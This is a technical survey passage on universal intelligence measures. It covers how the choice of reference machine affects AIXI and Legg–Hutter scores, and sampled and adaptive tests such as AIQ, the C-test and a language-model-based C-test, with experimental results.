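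The third result is that any computable policy can score within ε of the maximum under suitable weights. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes a policy of doing nothing. Their proof uses the dogmatic prior as the weights in the score. The chosen policy may still earn very little, but every policy that deviates from it at a step that matters loses nearly everything, so the maximum score is barely higher than the chosen policy's own. The two-button environment gives a simpler proof. If the policy's first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and this environment has weight 0.99, the policy scores at least 0.99, and no policy can score above 1. But every other policy with the same first action does just as well, whereas the dogmatic weights can single out one policy's whole course of action.

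These examples show that a statement like "this agent has a universal intelligence of 0.8" tells us nothing until we know the machine. A ranking of two agents has the same problem. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective", which is fair if any universal machine is allowed. It would be too strong as a claim about every restricted set of machines, since they don't study how much scores vary between, say, common programming languages. (Later researchers did test this on a small scale.)

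### No policy is better than another everywhere

Pareto optimality is a way to compare agents without weighting the environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which seems to give it an advantage that doesn't depend on the reference machine.

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property when the set contains all computable environments. If a challenger is supposed to beat a policy, the two must act differently after some history that both could reach, because otherwise their results would always be the same. One can then construct an environment that first plays out this history. If the agent next takes the action the original policy would take, it gets a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise it gets 0 forever. The challenger does worse in this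 environment, so it doesn't do at least as well as the original policy in every environment. The environment is computable even if the original policy isn't, because its program needs only the finite history and one action. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, extends the proof to policies that choose at random.

The policy that always does nothing is therefore Pareto optimal, and so is the reward minimiser. It also follows that one deterministic policy can't be ahead of another under all weights if the two differ after a history that both could reach, at a step early enough to affect value. For each policy, there is an environment of this kind that favours it, and by the mixing lemma some universal prior gives that environment nearly all the weight and so ranks that policy higher. Restricting the test to fairly simple environments doesn't avoid this, because the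 environments in the proof need only finitely many states.

### Prediction is much less fragile

Universal priors can still be useful for prediction. When a universal prior predicts a computable sequence of bits, the number of mistakes is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. By the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine therefore adds at most a fixed number of mistakes to this limit. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) notes that this number can be very large, but a predictor with a bad reference machine does eventually stop making mistakes.

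An agent that acts doesn't have this guarantee because it sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly on any reference machine, but it may never learn that a different policy would have earned more.

The theorems prove that bad machines exist, but they leave open whether ordinary ones are bad. It would be strange to arrive at a dogmatic prior by accident when writing an interpreter for a normal programming language. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI's prior is "not an arbitrary choice" and follows from first principles. That may be a good defence of preferring shorter programs, but it doesn't determine which machine should be used to measure their length. The priors in Leike and Hutter's proofs also come from program lengths on universal machines.

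Choosing a sensible reference machine wouldn't solve every problem either. Leike describes a result by Laurent Orseau that holds for AIXI with any universal prior. In the example, one action earns 1/2 at each step, and the other leads through a long stretch with no reward. At some point AIXI judges its current strategy good enough and stops trying the second action. If the environment later changes so that the second action leads to a reward of 1, AIXI doesn't notice and stays 1/2 below the best possible value forever.

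One exception is an agent that considers only environments with finitely many states, where it can always get back to any state, and that looks further and further ahead as it ages. This agent learns to act optimally from any prior that gives each of these environments some weight, because it has time to try things and no mistake is permanent. If it looks only a fixed distance ahead, a dogmatic prior can trap it even in these environments.

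### Searching for a natural machine

The obvious repair is to rule out unnatural machines, which people have tried to do in several ways. Hibbard proposes a machine based on an ordinary programming language with operations on numbers. Numbers can describe much of the physical world, and short numerical programs tend to respond to similar actions in similar ways, so an agent can learn from experience that never repeats exactly. The longer version of Hibbard's paper also sets lower and upper limits on program length, so that a few very short programs can't dominate. The repaired score still isn't neutral, since Hibbard's stated aim is to skew the weights towards environments like our world.

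In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller looks instead for a mathematical criterion for which machines are unnatural. His example is a machine rigged, like Hibbard's, to favour one item, in this case a string of a million random bits. It prints the string when given the program 0, and if a program starts with 1, it runs the rest as a simple machine would. The rigged machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the simple one, but the simple machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate the rigged one. So unnatural machines may be the ones that are hard for other machines to imitate.

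Müller makes this precise with a random walk between machines. After a universal machine reads one bit, the way it handles all further input defines a machine, which may differ from the original. The walk moves to that machine and reads another bit, choosing the bit at random whenever both values lead to a universal machine. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares would be natural weights. Rigged machines would have small shares, and one could average over all machines instead of picking one.

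No stationary shares exist for the walk over the set of all universal machines. Müller shows this by constructing an endless chain of universal machines in which each one mostly imitates a slightly modified copy of itself. Once the walk enters the chain, it has a chance of at least 0.28 of following it forever.

They do exist for some smaller sets. In one of Müller's examples, every machine in the set switches to imitating one particular machine when a certain string appears in its input, so the walk keeps returning to that machine. But someone has to choose the string and the machine. A more general difficulty is that any set that works can be turned into another by relabelling all its machines' outputs in the same computable way, for example by swapping every 0 and 1. The relabelled machines imitate each other exactly as before, so the new set is equally good, but it usually gives particular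 strings different weights. Müller compares this to recording the state of a gas, where one can list the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round, and the mathematics doesn't determine which order is right. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail for this reason.

The argument is about strings, but it seems to apply to environments too. Swapping the names of the up and down buttons turns the weights that made AIXI do badly into weights that favour it. A criterion based only on how machines imitate each other can't distinguish these two cases.

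### Asking for short compilers

A more modest proposal is to start from a reference machine that people already accept and require any other machine to be close to it. Two machines are close if a short program, called a compiler, lets each run the other's programs. Leike and Hutter calculate upper limits for their own bad machines. In the table, K is complexity on the accepted machine, and the constants are the same for all policies and lifetimes.

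| Bad machine | Extra bits to run it on the accepted machine | Extra bits to run the accepted machine on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime m | K(accepted machine) + K(m) + constant | m |
| Dogmatic, policy π and threshold ε | K(accepted machine) + K(π) + K(ε) + constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

The requirement works fairly well against indifference. Making an agent indifferent for a million steps takes up to a million bits in the last column, so a limit of 1,000 bits should exclude this construction except when the agent's lifetime is short.

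Limiting the distance from the accepted machine works badly against dogma. With ε = 0.01, the last column gives 7 bits. The other column depends on the policy's complexity, and pressing up forever is about as simple as a policy can be. A machine that is dogmatic about a simple policy can therefore be close to the accepted machine in both directions. Seven bits is less than one character of ordinary text, but it is enough to stop AIXI from ever trying the other button while pressing up yields more than 0.01. A strict limit would exclude machines that are dogmatic about complicated policies, but it would hardly help against simple bad policies, which seem more likely to slip in unnoticed.

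Leike adds a case where the last column is zero, using AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI that Hutter designed. AIXItl runs a program only after finding a proof that the program never overstates its own expected reward. Leike's machine searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic as it runs, and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. Assuming arithmetic is consistent, it never does, so the machine gives the same outputs as the accepted one. But Gödel showed that the consistency of arithmetic can't be proved within arithmetic, so AIXItl can't verify any program on this machine and has none to run. No limit on compilers could exclude this machine, because translating programs for it adds nothing to their length. However, the example affects only the approximate agent and leaves the weights in the score unchanged.

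Even where the requirement works, it only moves the problem, as Leike and Hutter say, because someone still has to choose the accepted machine. To the extent that people agree on that machine, the requirement would limit the damage to both AIXI's beliefs and the score's weights.

### Making the agent explore

The dogmatic AIXI fails because it never tries anything else, so another option is to change the agent instead of the reference machine. Leike discusses two ways to do this. BayesExp, designed by Tor Lattimore, behaves like AIXI most of the time, but when it could learn enough about its environment, it switches to an exploration phase in which it maximises expected information instead of reward. Thompson sampling picks one environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. A Thompson-sampling agent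 with a dogmatic prior would eventually pick an environment without the threat and press down.

BayesExp and Thompson sampling both overcome a bad prior in the long run, whatever the reference machine. If the distance they look ahead grows slowly enough, BayesExp's average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment. Leike proves a similar result for Thompson sampling, whose expected shortfall goes to zero.

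However, the guarantee only compares the agent with the best that is possible from its current situation, not from where it started. An agent stuck in a trap with no way out and no rewards counts as optimal, because no action could improve matters. To meet the guarantee, an agent also has to explore traps, because one of them might contain something valuable. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the formulation that either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal. BayesExp will take actions that it already expects to be dangerous or to lose a lot of reward. The guarantee also doesn't constrain performance over any finite number of steps, so an agent could waste its first billion steps and still satisfy it. The results are much better if environments always allow recovery from mistakes. The agent's average reward per step then catches up with the best policy's,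 under some conditions on discounting.

Adding exploration fixes the agent but doesn't fix the measure. AIXI with matching beliefs still has the highest score on any given machine, so BayesExp can at best equal it, and its extra exploring will usually lower its score. Whoever chooses the weights can also still put a weight of 0.99 on an environment where BayesExp's first action leads to hell.

### Averaging over machines, and agents that model themselves

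Averaging over all universal machines instead of picking one still requires a choice, namely how much weight to give each machine. Young studies this for prediction, using a method called hierarchical Solomonoff induction. It assigns a weight to every universal machine and predicts with the weighted average of their priors. The set of weights is called a hyperprior. Young proves that the possible averages are exactly the ordinary universal priors. Any hyperprior produces a prior that some single universal machine would have given, and every universal prior can be produced by averaging in this way.

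The hyperprior makes it possible to learn from a whole dataset. Each new sequence moves weight towards the machines that predicted it well. If the machine that generated the data starts with weight 2^(−20), the method loses at most 20 bits in total compared with knowing that machine from the start. Over 1,000 sequences, that is at most 0.02 bits each, so a poor initial choice matters less as the number of sequences grows.

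This is encouraging for prediction, but it doesn't fix a dogmatic agent. Data the agent collects while always pressing up can't distinguish machines that disagree only about pressing down. The data needed to do so would have to come from somewhere else, such as records of agents that behaved differently. One could also set the weights in the score by conditioning on a dataset of environments, but whoever assembled the dataset would then be choosing the goal distribution.

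In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend AIXI to agents that are part of the world they model and predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis is a whole universe, consisting of a policy and an environment. Meulemans et al. prove that under a prior based on program length, beliefs about the policy and beliefs about the environment are never independent, whichever universal machine and program encoding are used. When a policy and an environment share a large piece of code, one program can describe both more briefly than two separate programs could. The agent's own behaviour can then be evidence about other agents that resemble it.

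This result holds for every reference machine because it claims only that, for any level of similarity, some pair of policy and environment exceeds it. The similarity of a particular pair, roughly the number of bits saved by describing the two together, still depends on the machine and the encoding. A modest change of machine would make little difference to this number for two agents that share millions of bits of code, but it could determine whether two simple agents count as similar at all.

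## The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, a sampled version of the score

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned universal intelligence into a practical test to find out how the measure behaves on an ordinary reference machine. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) estimates the score by averaging an agent's rewards over thousands of randomly generated environments.

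### Drawing environments at random

The test generates a program by flipping a fair coin for each bit until the program is complete. It runs this program as an environment for a fixed number of steps, records the agent's average reward per step, and starts again with a new program. After N programs the estimate is

AIQ(π) = (1/N) × Σ (average reward of π in program i).

The formula contains no weights because programs are drawn by coin flips, so each extra bit already halves a program's chance of being drawn. In 2007, Legg and Hutter suggested drawing random programs and then weighting each result by the program's length. If the programs come from coin flips, this would count length twice, and each extra bit would cut a program's influence to a quarter instead of a half.

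Sampling also removes the need to find the shortest program for an environment. If three programs, of 3, 5 and 5 bits, all produce the same environment, the coin flips generate one of them with probability 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16, so the environment turns up about 1,875 times in 10,000 draws. Legg and Hutter's formula would give it a weight of 1/8, for the shortest program alone, which someone would first have to find. Such searches take a lot of computation. For an earlier test called the C-test, calculating the complexity of one 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs. The disadvantage of sampling is that the tester never learns how complex an environment is, only the length of one program that produces it.

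A finite sample also misses most environments. An environment with a weight of 2^(−20) has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 draws. A program for chess would be far longer than 20 bits on a simple machine, so in practice an AIQ test will never include chess.

### The BF reference machine

Legg and Veness chose BF, Urban Müller's eight-symbol programming language. A BF program works on a tape of cells, each holding a small whole number. Two symbols move along the tape, two raise or lower the current cell by one, one reads an input, one writes an output, and two mark the start and end of a loop. Random BF programs are easy to generate because the language has no syntax errors to avoid. Legg and Veness added a symbol that writes a random number, so that environments can involve chance.

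At each step, the test puts the agent's action on an input tape and runs the program. The first number the program writes is the reward, which the test scales to between −100 and 100, and the next is the observation. In the standard version, called BF 5, numbers run from 0 to 4 and wrap around. The program `,+.#` reads the action, adds one, writes the result as the reward and ends. Action 3 gives 4, the highest reward, while action 4 wraps around to 0, the lowest. An agent that tries every action a few times will soon settle on action 3.

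A simple machine like this favours small abstract puzzles of the kind found in some IQ tests. Legg and Veness point out that a machine like the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one like Prolog would favour logical rules. A more complex machine could have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, which would give more weight to problems like those agents meet in the real world. Legg and Veness started with a simple machine because complex ones are much harder to develop.

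### Practical choices that change the weights

The test discards any program that computes for more than 1,000 steps in a turn, so short but very slow programs get no weight. About 90% of programs stay within the limit, and raising it had no measurable effect on the results.

The test also discards programs that never read the agent's action or never write anything. If a program doesn't read the action, every agent gets the same reward on average, so dropping it can't change which agent comes first. Legg and Veness also put the agent's earlier actions on the input tape along with the latest one. This favours environments that respond to past behaviour, because their programs become shorter and so get more weight.

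AIQ also treats time differently, because in practice a tester can't check whether a program obeys Legg and Hutter's bound on total reward. Legg and Veness considered discounting, but it would give the least weight to the later steps, when agents have learned the most. They instead count every step equally in an episode of fixed length. A lucky first action then hardly changes the average, since it affects one reward out of 100,000. But the tester has to choose the episode length, and the results below show that this choice affects the ranking.

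The first bit of each program determines whether the test reverses the sign of all its rewards. A program that gives −50 at every step gives +50 after the reversal, so the two versions cancel out. Agents that act at random therefore have an AIQ of zero, a baseline that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggested in 2010.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) works out the theory behind this bit. A reference machine is symmetric if every environment is exactly as complex as its copy with reversed rewards. On a symmetric machine, every agent that ignores its rewards has a universal intelligence of zero, because it behaves identically in an environment and in the reversed copy, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Deep Blue would score zero, because it tries to win at chess even when the environment punishes winning. An agent that seeks punishment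 as skilfully as another seeks reward gets the negative of the other agent's score.

Alexander and Hutter propose symmetry as one criterion for an acceptable reference machine. It rules out some machines, but it doesn't prevent rigging, because their method can make any machine symmetric by adding one bit to each program. If we apply this method to Hibbard's chess machine, chess and reversed chess each get a weight of 1/4. The score then depends mostly on whether an agent can play chess and can tell from its rewards whether it should win or lose.

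### What the first experiment found

Legg and Veness tested six agents. Random acts at random. Freq ignores observations and usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far. Q(0) uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action after each observation. Q(λ) also passes credit back to earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a model of its environment and simulating possible futures. Legg and Veness searched for good settings for each agent and used 10,000 sampled programs per test, except for MC-AIXI, which needs much more computation.

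In episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the order listed in the last paragraph, with MC-AIXI first. Random scored zero, as intended. The graph in the published version, Legg and Veness (2013), shows all the other scores between 35 and 60. Scores fell in shorter episodes because the agents had less time to learn, but the order stayed the same except for MC-AIXI. Its complex model seems to learn slowly, and Legg and Veness failed to find a version that did equally well in short episodes.

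The agents are now mainly of historical interest, but the results are still useful for judging the measure. The score ranked agents in the order their designers expected, on a machine that nobody had rigged. Episode length works much like a weight, because a tester who prefers long episodes favours agents that learn slowly but end up doing well. Freq, which ignores observations, scored in the same range as agents that use them, so the sampled environments can't have rewarded the use of observations very much.

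Legg and Veness also varied the power of MC-AIXI in episodes of 50,000 steps. Its score rose consistently as it simulated more futures. Letting it take more of the past into account seemed to stop helping fairly early, but the measurements were too noisy to be sure. Legg and Veness suggest that larger models may need longer episodes to be useful. Another possibility is that most of the environments are too simple to need larger models.

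### What the sampled environments contain

To see which programs dominate the average, Legg and Veness generated 200,000 programs that met their criteria. Almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but programs of 20 symbols or more still had a substantial share of the weight. They read some of the programs and found those with fewer than five symbols dull, while many with about 30 seemed incomprehensible. This looks like a good answer to the worry that trivial tasks dominate the score.

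However, a long program doesn't necessarily do anything complicated. Vadinský (2018), in *Using Semantic Analysis to Improve Environments in the AIQ Test*, searched another 200,000 programs for patterns of symbols that reveal what a program does. About 74% contained code whose result is overwritten before it is used. In about 17% the reward was always random, whatever the agent did, and in about 34% it depended on the agent's action in a trivial way, as in `,+.#`. These figures are rough, since a pattern search can miss some programs of a given kind. Still, about half of the weight goes to environments where the agent can learn either nothing or only which action gives the most reward. This probably explains why Freq did so well.

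Vadinský then filtered the programs, which cut the share with random rewards to 4% and raised the share with trivial ones to 41%. At 100,000 steps the average AIQ was 8.7 points higher than in a sample from which Vadinský had removed only some pointless code. That is a large change on a graph that runs from 35 to 60, but the drop in random-reward programs accounts for most of it. If an agent scores 55 and earns nothing on average in 17% of the programs, it must average about 66 in the rest. With only 4% of such programs, it would score about 64. This effect multiplies every agent's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking. But an AIQ of 55 can't be interpreted without knowing the exact sample of programs, even on a single reference machine.

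### Do the results survive a change of machine?

Legg and Veness repeated their tests with 2, 10 and 20 symbols on the tape instead of 5. They also gave the agents more observations per step, swapped the order of reward and observation, and tried discounting, which gave results consistent with those from shorter episodes. They describe the results as qualitatively the same, although agents took longer to learn when they had more actions and observations. Legg and Hutter had similarly said in 2007 that natural choices of machine made little difference to how simple agents ranked.

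Later replications only partly agree with the original results. In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) generated new programs and reran the standard test. The table gives the new score minus the original for three episode lengths.

| Agent | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
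| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| MC-AIXI | +3.5 | −0.1 | −4.3 |

The margin of error is about 0.6 or 0.7 for the first four agents and just under 2 for MC-AIXI. The simpler agents' scores barely changed, and the agents' best scores kept their original order. MC-AIXI's scores differed more, possibly because nobody knows which settings Legg and Veness used. Vadinský tried 840 combinations of settings, and at 100,000 steps the averages for groups of similar combinations ranged from about 27 to 52. MC-AIXI's rank therefore depends heavily on how long the tester searches for good settings.

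Changing the number of symbols gave a different result from the one Legg and Veness reported. The order of the agents changed, and every agent except Freq did worse as the number of possible actions grew, especially MC-AIXI. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings may have suited the five-symbol machine too closely. If so, better settings might restore the original order, but if the settings stay the same, a fairly small change to the machine can change the ranking. Giving the agents two or three observations per step instead of one made little difference, except to MC-AIXI.

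*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), the full account of the replication, concludes that the test is reliable overall but sensitive to the reference machine and other settings. The differences between agents are also small, which may mean that the environments aren't complex enough. Consistent with this, *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) found that two deep reinforcement learning methods, which train neural networks by reward, and Q-learning all reached similar maximum scores with enough training. Large differences appeared only when training was short.

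All of these experiments used BF. Legg and Veness admit that they had "only provided one data point" for their belief that a simple, natural machine gives sensible results, though they were encouraged that BF was the first machine they tried. Their variations are also milder than they may seem, because a BF program has the same length whether its cells hold 5 values or 20. The program `,+.#` is therefore equally likely to be sampled on either version, and on both it rewards one particular action. Hibbard's chess machine and the dogmatic priors cause problems by making a long program short, which none of these variations does. Running the same agents on an unrelated language would be a stronger check. Legg and Veness suggest the C-test's machine, which would only need extra instructions for reading and writing.

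Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a very different kind of reference machine, but for continuing sequences rather than for interactive environments. The machine is a large language model, and its programs are prompts in ordinary language. The list of English kings and queens is simple for this machine because a few common words are enough to retrieve it, whereas a BF program would have to encode every name.

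## Weighting tests by difficulty

If a score weights environments by simplicity, a simple program can outrank a more capable agent. Suppose there is one environment of each program length from 1 to 20 bits, weighted by 2^(−length), and acting at random earns 0 in all of them. A simple program scores 1 in the three shortest environments and 0 in the rest, while a more capable agent scores 0.8 in every environment. The simple program's weighted score is 0.875 and the agent's is about 0.80, because the three shortest environments have about seven eighths of the weight.

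In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) estimate that about 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have some 95% of the weight in Legg and Hutter's score. The exact share depends on the reference machine, and the weight was less concentrated in the BF programs sampled for AIQ. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also doubt that an agent that solves everything below 20 bits and nothing above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere.

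Other scoring rules reverse the result in the example:

| Rule | Simple program | Capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 2^(−length) | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| Equal weights, only environments above 10 bits | 0 | 0.80 |
| Equal weights for all 20 lengths | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Longest environment in which the agent beats chance | 3 bits | 20 bits |

Hibbard's lower limit on program length would also make the score depend less on the reference machine, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that it isn't clear where to set the limit. Simple environments are also needed to test agents of low ability, and testing in complex ones takes longer. An adaptive test doesn't need a fixed range of difficulty, because it moves to harder environments when the agent does well and to easier ones when it does badly.

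An environment's complexity is a poor guide to its difficulty. This is a problem for reporting the most complex environment in which an agent beats chance, a method that would avoid weights. For example, an environment could behave like one simple environment if the agent's first action is up, and like another if it is down. Its program is about as long as the programs for the two simple environments combined, but the agent only ever faces one of them. Someone could join many simple environments this way to build an environment of any complexity in which a simple program still does well.

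### Levin's Kt and the original C-test

Levin's Kt complexity is a better measure of difficulty for problems where the solver has to find a hidden rule. It adds running time to program length:

Kt(x) = the minimum, over programs p that output x, of (length of p in bits + log₂ of the steps p takes).

The logarithm comes from a search method that Levin published in 1973. It works in rounds and halves a program's running time for each extra bit of length, so in round k a program of length L runs for 2^(k−L) steps. A program that needs t steps finishes in round L + log₂ t. Since the weights 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, round k takes at most 2^k steps. Finding x therefore takes roughly 2^Kt steps, and Kt is the logarithm of that number.

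For example, a program of 10 bits that runs for 1,024 steps finishes in round 20, while one of 15 bits that runs for 8 steps finishes in round 18. If both output x, the search finds the longer program first, in about a quarter of the time it would take to find the shorter one. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, because a program that lists x gives an upper limit on Kt, so only finitely many programs and running times need checking.

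Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt in 1998 to build the C-test (C for comprehension). The test shows the start of a sequence of letters and asks what comes next. After a, d, g, j the answer is m, with a Kt of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x alternates between one series going backwards through the alphabet and another going forwards in steps of two, so the answer is g, with a Kt of 12.

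A sequence qualifies for the C-test only if no rule of about the same complexity gives a different continuation. The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails because the next letter is c if the nth letter appears n times, but d if every letter after a appears twice. This requirement makes the answers less dependent on the reference machine, since a modest change in program lengths won't make a different rule the simplest, but the difficulties still depend on the machine.

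In *C-tests revisited*, Hernández-Orallo (2015) computes the score by summing, over difficulties h, h^e times the share of items at that difficulty that the agent answers correctly. With e = 0 all difficulties count equally, and with e = 1 difficulty 14 counts twice as much as difficulty 7. The tester has to choose e, but the score no longer favours easy items automatically.

People did worse on C-test items with a higher Kt, and their scores correlated with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. However, Dowe and P. Sanghi showed in 2003 that specialised programs could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test also had important limitations and might measure only part of intelligence.

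### An adaptive test for agents that act

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test extends the idea from sequences to environments. They wanted a single test for people, animals and machines of any speed, which the tester could stop at any moment and still get an approximate score.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require that, at every point, at least two sequences of actions lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. An agent can make an irreversible mistake, but it can't reach a state where nothing it does affects its reward. Draughts fails this requirement because some positions are lost whatever the player does. It would pass if losing after 45 moves earned more than losing after 25. The requirement also rules out the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, where the reward stays at 0 forever. A hell with tiny differences in reward would still pass unless the tester sets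 a minimum difference, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention as an option.

They also require that a random agent averages zero, as it does in AIQ, with rewards between −1 and 1. If some environments gave high rewards for almost any behaviour and others gave negative rewards for it, an agent's average reward across them would be a poor measure of its ability.

The test measures complexity with a version of Kt: the length of an environment's program plus the logarithm of its slowest response time. It starts at complexity 1 and allows one microsecond in the first environment. After each environment, it multiplies the complexity level by 1 + r/2, where r is the agent's average reward in that environment. A reward of 0.6 at level 10 therefore leads to level 13, and a reward of −0.4 leads to level 8. The time allowed grows by half after every environment, so it reaches about one second after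 34 of them. The test never repeats an environment, and it raises the level if it runs out of new ones. An agent might fail slightly on purpose to return to easy environments, but a small negative reward lowers the level only a little.

The adaptive test's final score is the average reward over all the environments. This score weights difficulty implicitly, because the difficulty level rises with the rewards. When rewards are small, their total is roughly twice the natural logarithm of the level reached, so each doubling of the level adds about the same amount to the total. The test still needs a reference machine to measure complexity.

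### People scored no better than Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified, non-adaptive version on 20 people and on Q-learning. Each test took 350 moves across seven environments, each made of three to nine connected cells. Two objects, Good and Evil, moved between the cells by repeating the same fixed sequence of actions. Good left positive rewards and Evil left negative ones. The agent could see all the cells but had to work out which object was which. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols.

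Q-learning averaged 0.259 and people averaged 0.237, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did worse as the objects' movements became more complex, with correlations of −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people.

The people tested were PhD students and staff at a university department, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test probably wasn't general enough. They had also given Q-learning an advantage by trying 400 combinations of settings on environments of this kind and keeping the best.

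Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, later offered more explanations. The environments were simple enough for Q-learning to store a table of their states. The exercises were unrelated, so people couldn't reuse what they had learned. There was no noise, and Good and Evil never reacted to the agent. (This led to proposals for environments that contain other agents.)

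These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. They are also attempts to find what was wrong with the test, based on the belief that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. This is a sensible way to check a measure, but if researchers keep changing the environments until people win, they are partly choosing the goal distribution to fit their prior judgement about who is intelligent.

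### A language model as the reference machine

In October 2026, Hernández-Orallo returned to sequences with C-test ONE, the test that uses a large language model as its reference machine. Such a model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The main reference machine is a frozen copy of Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, set to always give the same output for the same input.

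Each token of a description in ordinary language adds −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with probability 1/2 adds 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 adds 10. Simply counting tokens would add about 17 bits for each one, however predictable it was. The difficulty of an item is the fewest bits needed for a description that works, plus log₂ of the number of tokens the model writes, including its reasoning, before it finishes its answer.

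The model calculates the number of bits in a description after seeing the visible terms, so the description only has to supply what they leave out. One item, which begins with 1 star, sweet, Monday, 2 stars, sour, Tuesday, alternates between Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week. A full description takes 131.5 bits, but the 13 visible terms reveal most of the rule. They show only four tastes, and without help Qwen3-14B went back to sweet after the fourth. The hint "basic tastes" took 30.8 bits and didn't help. "5 basic tastes" took 31.6 bits and led the model to the fifth taste, umami. The model wrote 1,184 tokens, which adds 10.2 bits, for a difficulty of 41.8 bits. Many of the models that later took the test also went back to sweet.

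#### How an item gets into the test

Another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents a rule and runs it several times to check that it always gives the same sequence. It then looks for simpler descriptions of the sequence, and for rival rules that match the visible terms but continue differently. Every rival must be at least about 20 bits more complex than the simplest description, which is roughly the complexity added by an exception to a rule. If any rival is simpler than that, the test shows more terms and repeats the check.

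Finally, the reference model has to continue the sequence correctly from the visible terms and one of the descriptions. Hernández-Orallo calls an item that passes this step certified. A weak model can certify items that stronger models fail, because following a rule is easier than finding it. This step also excludes some sequences that have short descriptions but are practically impossible to decipher, such as the output of a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input. Qwen3-14B can't calculate a hash, so it can't certify such an item.

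Of 151 generated items, 107 had a consistent rule, 71 of those also had no simple competing rule, and Qwen3-14B certified 51. Hernández-Orallo later found that three of the 51 had a simpler reading. One used the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers, but its five visible terms were all below 10, so they matched the ordinary Fibonacci sequence.

#### Results on twelve models

Twelve language models had three attempts at each item and had to give the next five terms correctly. The strongest was GPT-5.6 Sol. This table gives the share of correct attempts on the 51 certified items:

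| Difficulty | Items | All twelve models | Six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 bits | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 bits | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 bits | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 bits | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 bits | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The correlation between difficulty and accuracy was −0.79, which is strong evidence that the measure can predict which items models will do poorly on before any model has tried them. Most of this correlation comes from the cost of the description, since it is still −0.78 without the time term. The number of characters in the lowest-cost full description also correlates fairly well with accuracy, at −0.70.

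A model's ability is the difficulty at which a curve fitted to its results crosses 50%, so there is no need to add up weighted scores. Ten of the models also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and the two rankings correlate at 0.76.

The fitted curve for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380. Hernández-Orallo presents the range of about 190 bits between these points as room to measure more capable systems. Only ten items lie in this range. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct on 27% of its attempts at these items, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, and it solved two of them on most attempts.

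Five of these ten items were never solved by any of the twelve models, so the window contains very hard problems. But two others seem to be in the window mainly because Qwen3-14B needed a description that spelled out lists, such as the chess pieces and the colours of the rainbow, and the six strongest models got these two right on most attempts. The window may therefore be narrower than it looks, and a few dozen more items at the top would show this better than a wider range of difficulties.

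### Changing the reference model

Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other small models, Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3-8B.

| Reference model | Certified items | Correlation of difficulty with accuracy | Hardest item | Where GPT-5.6 Sol's curve falls below one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | −0.79 | 380 bits | 190 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | −0.72 | 187 bits | 178 bits |
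| Qwen3-8B | 32 | −0.53 | 190 bits | 283 bits |

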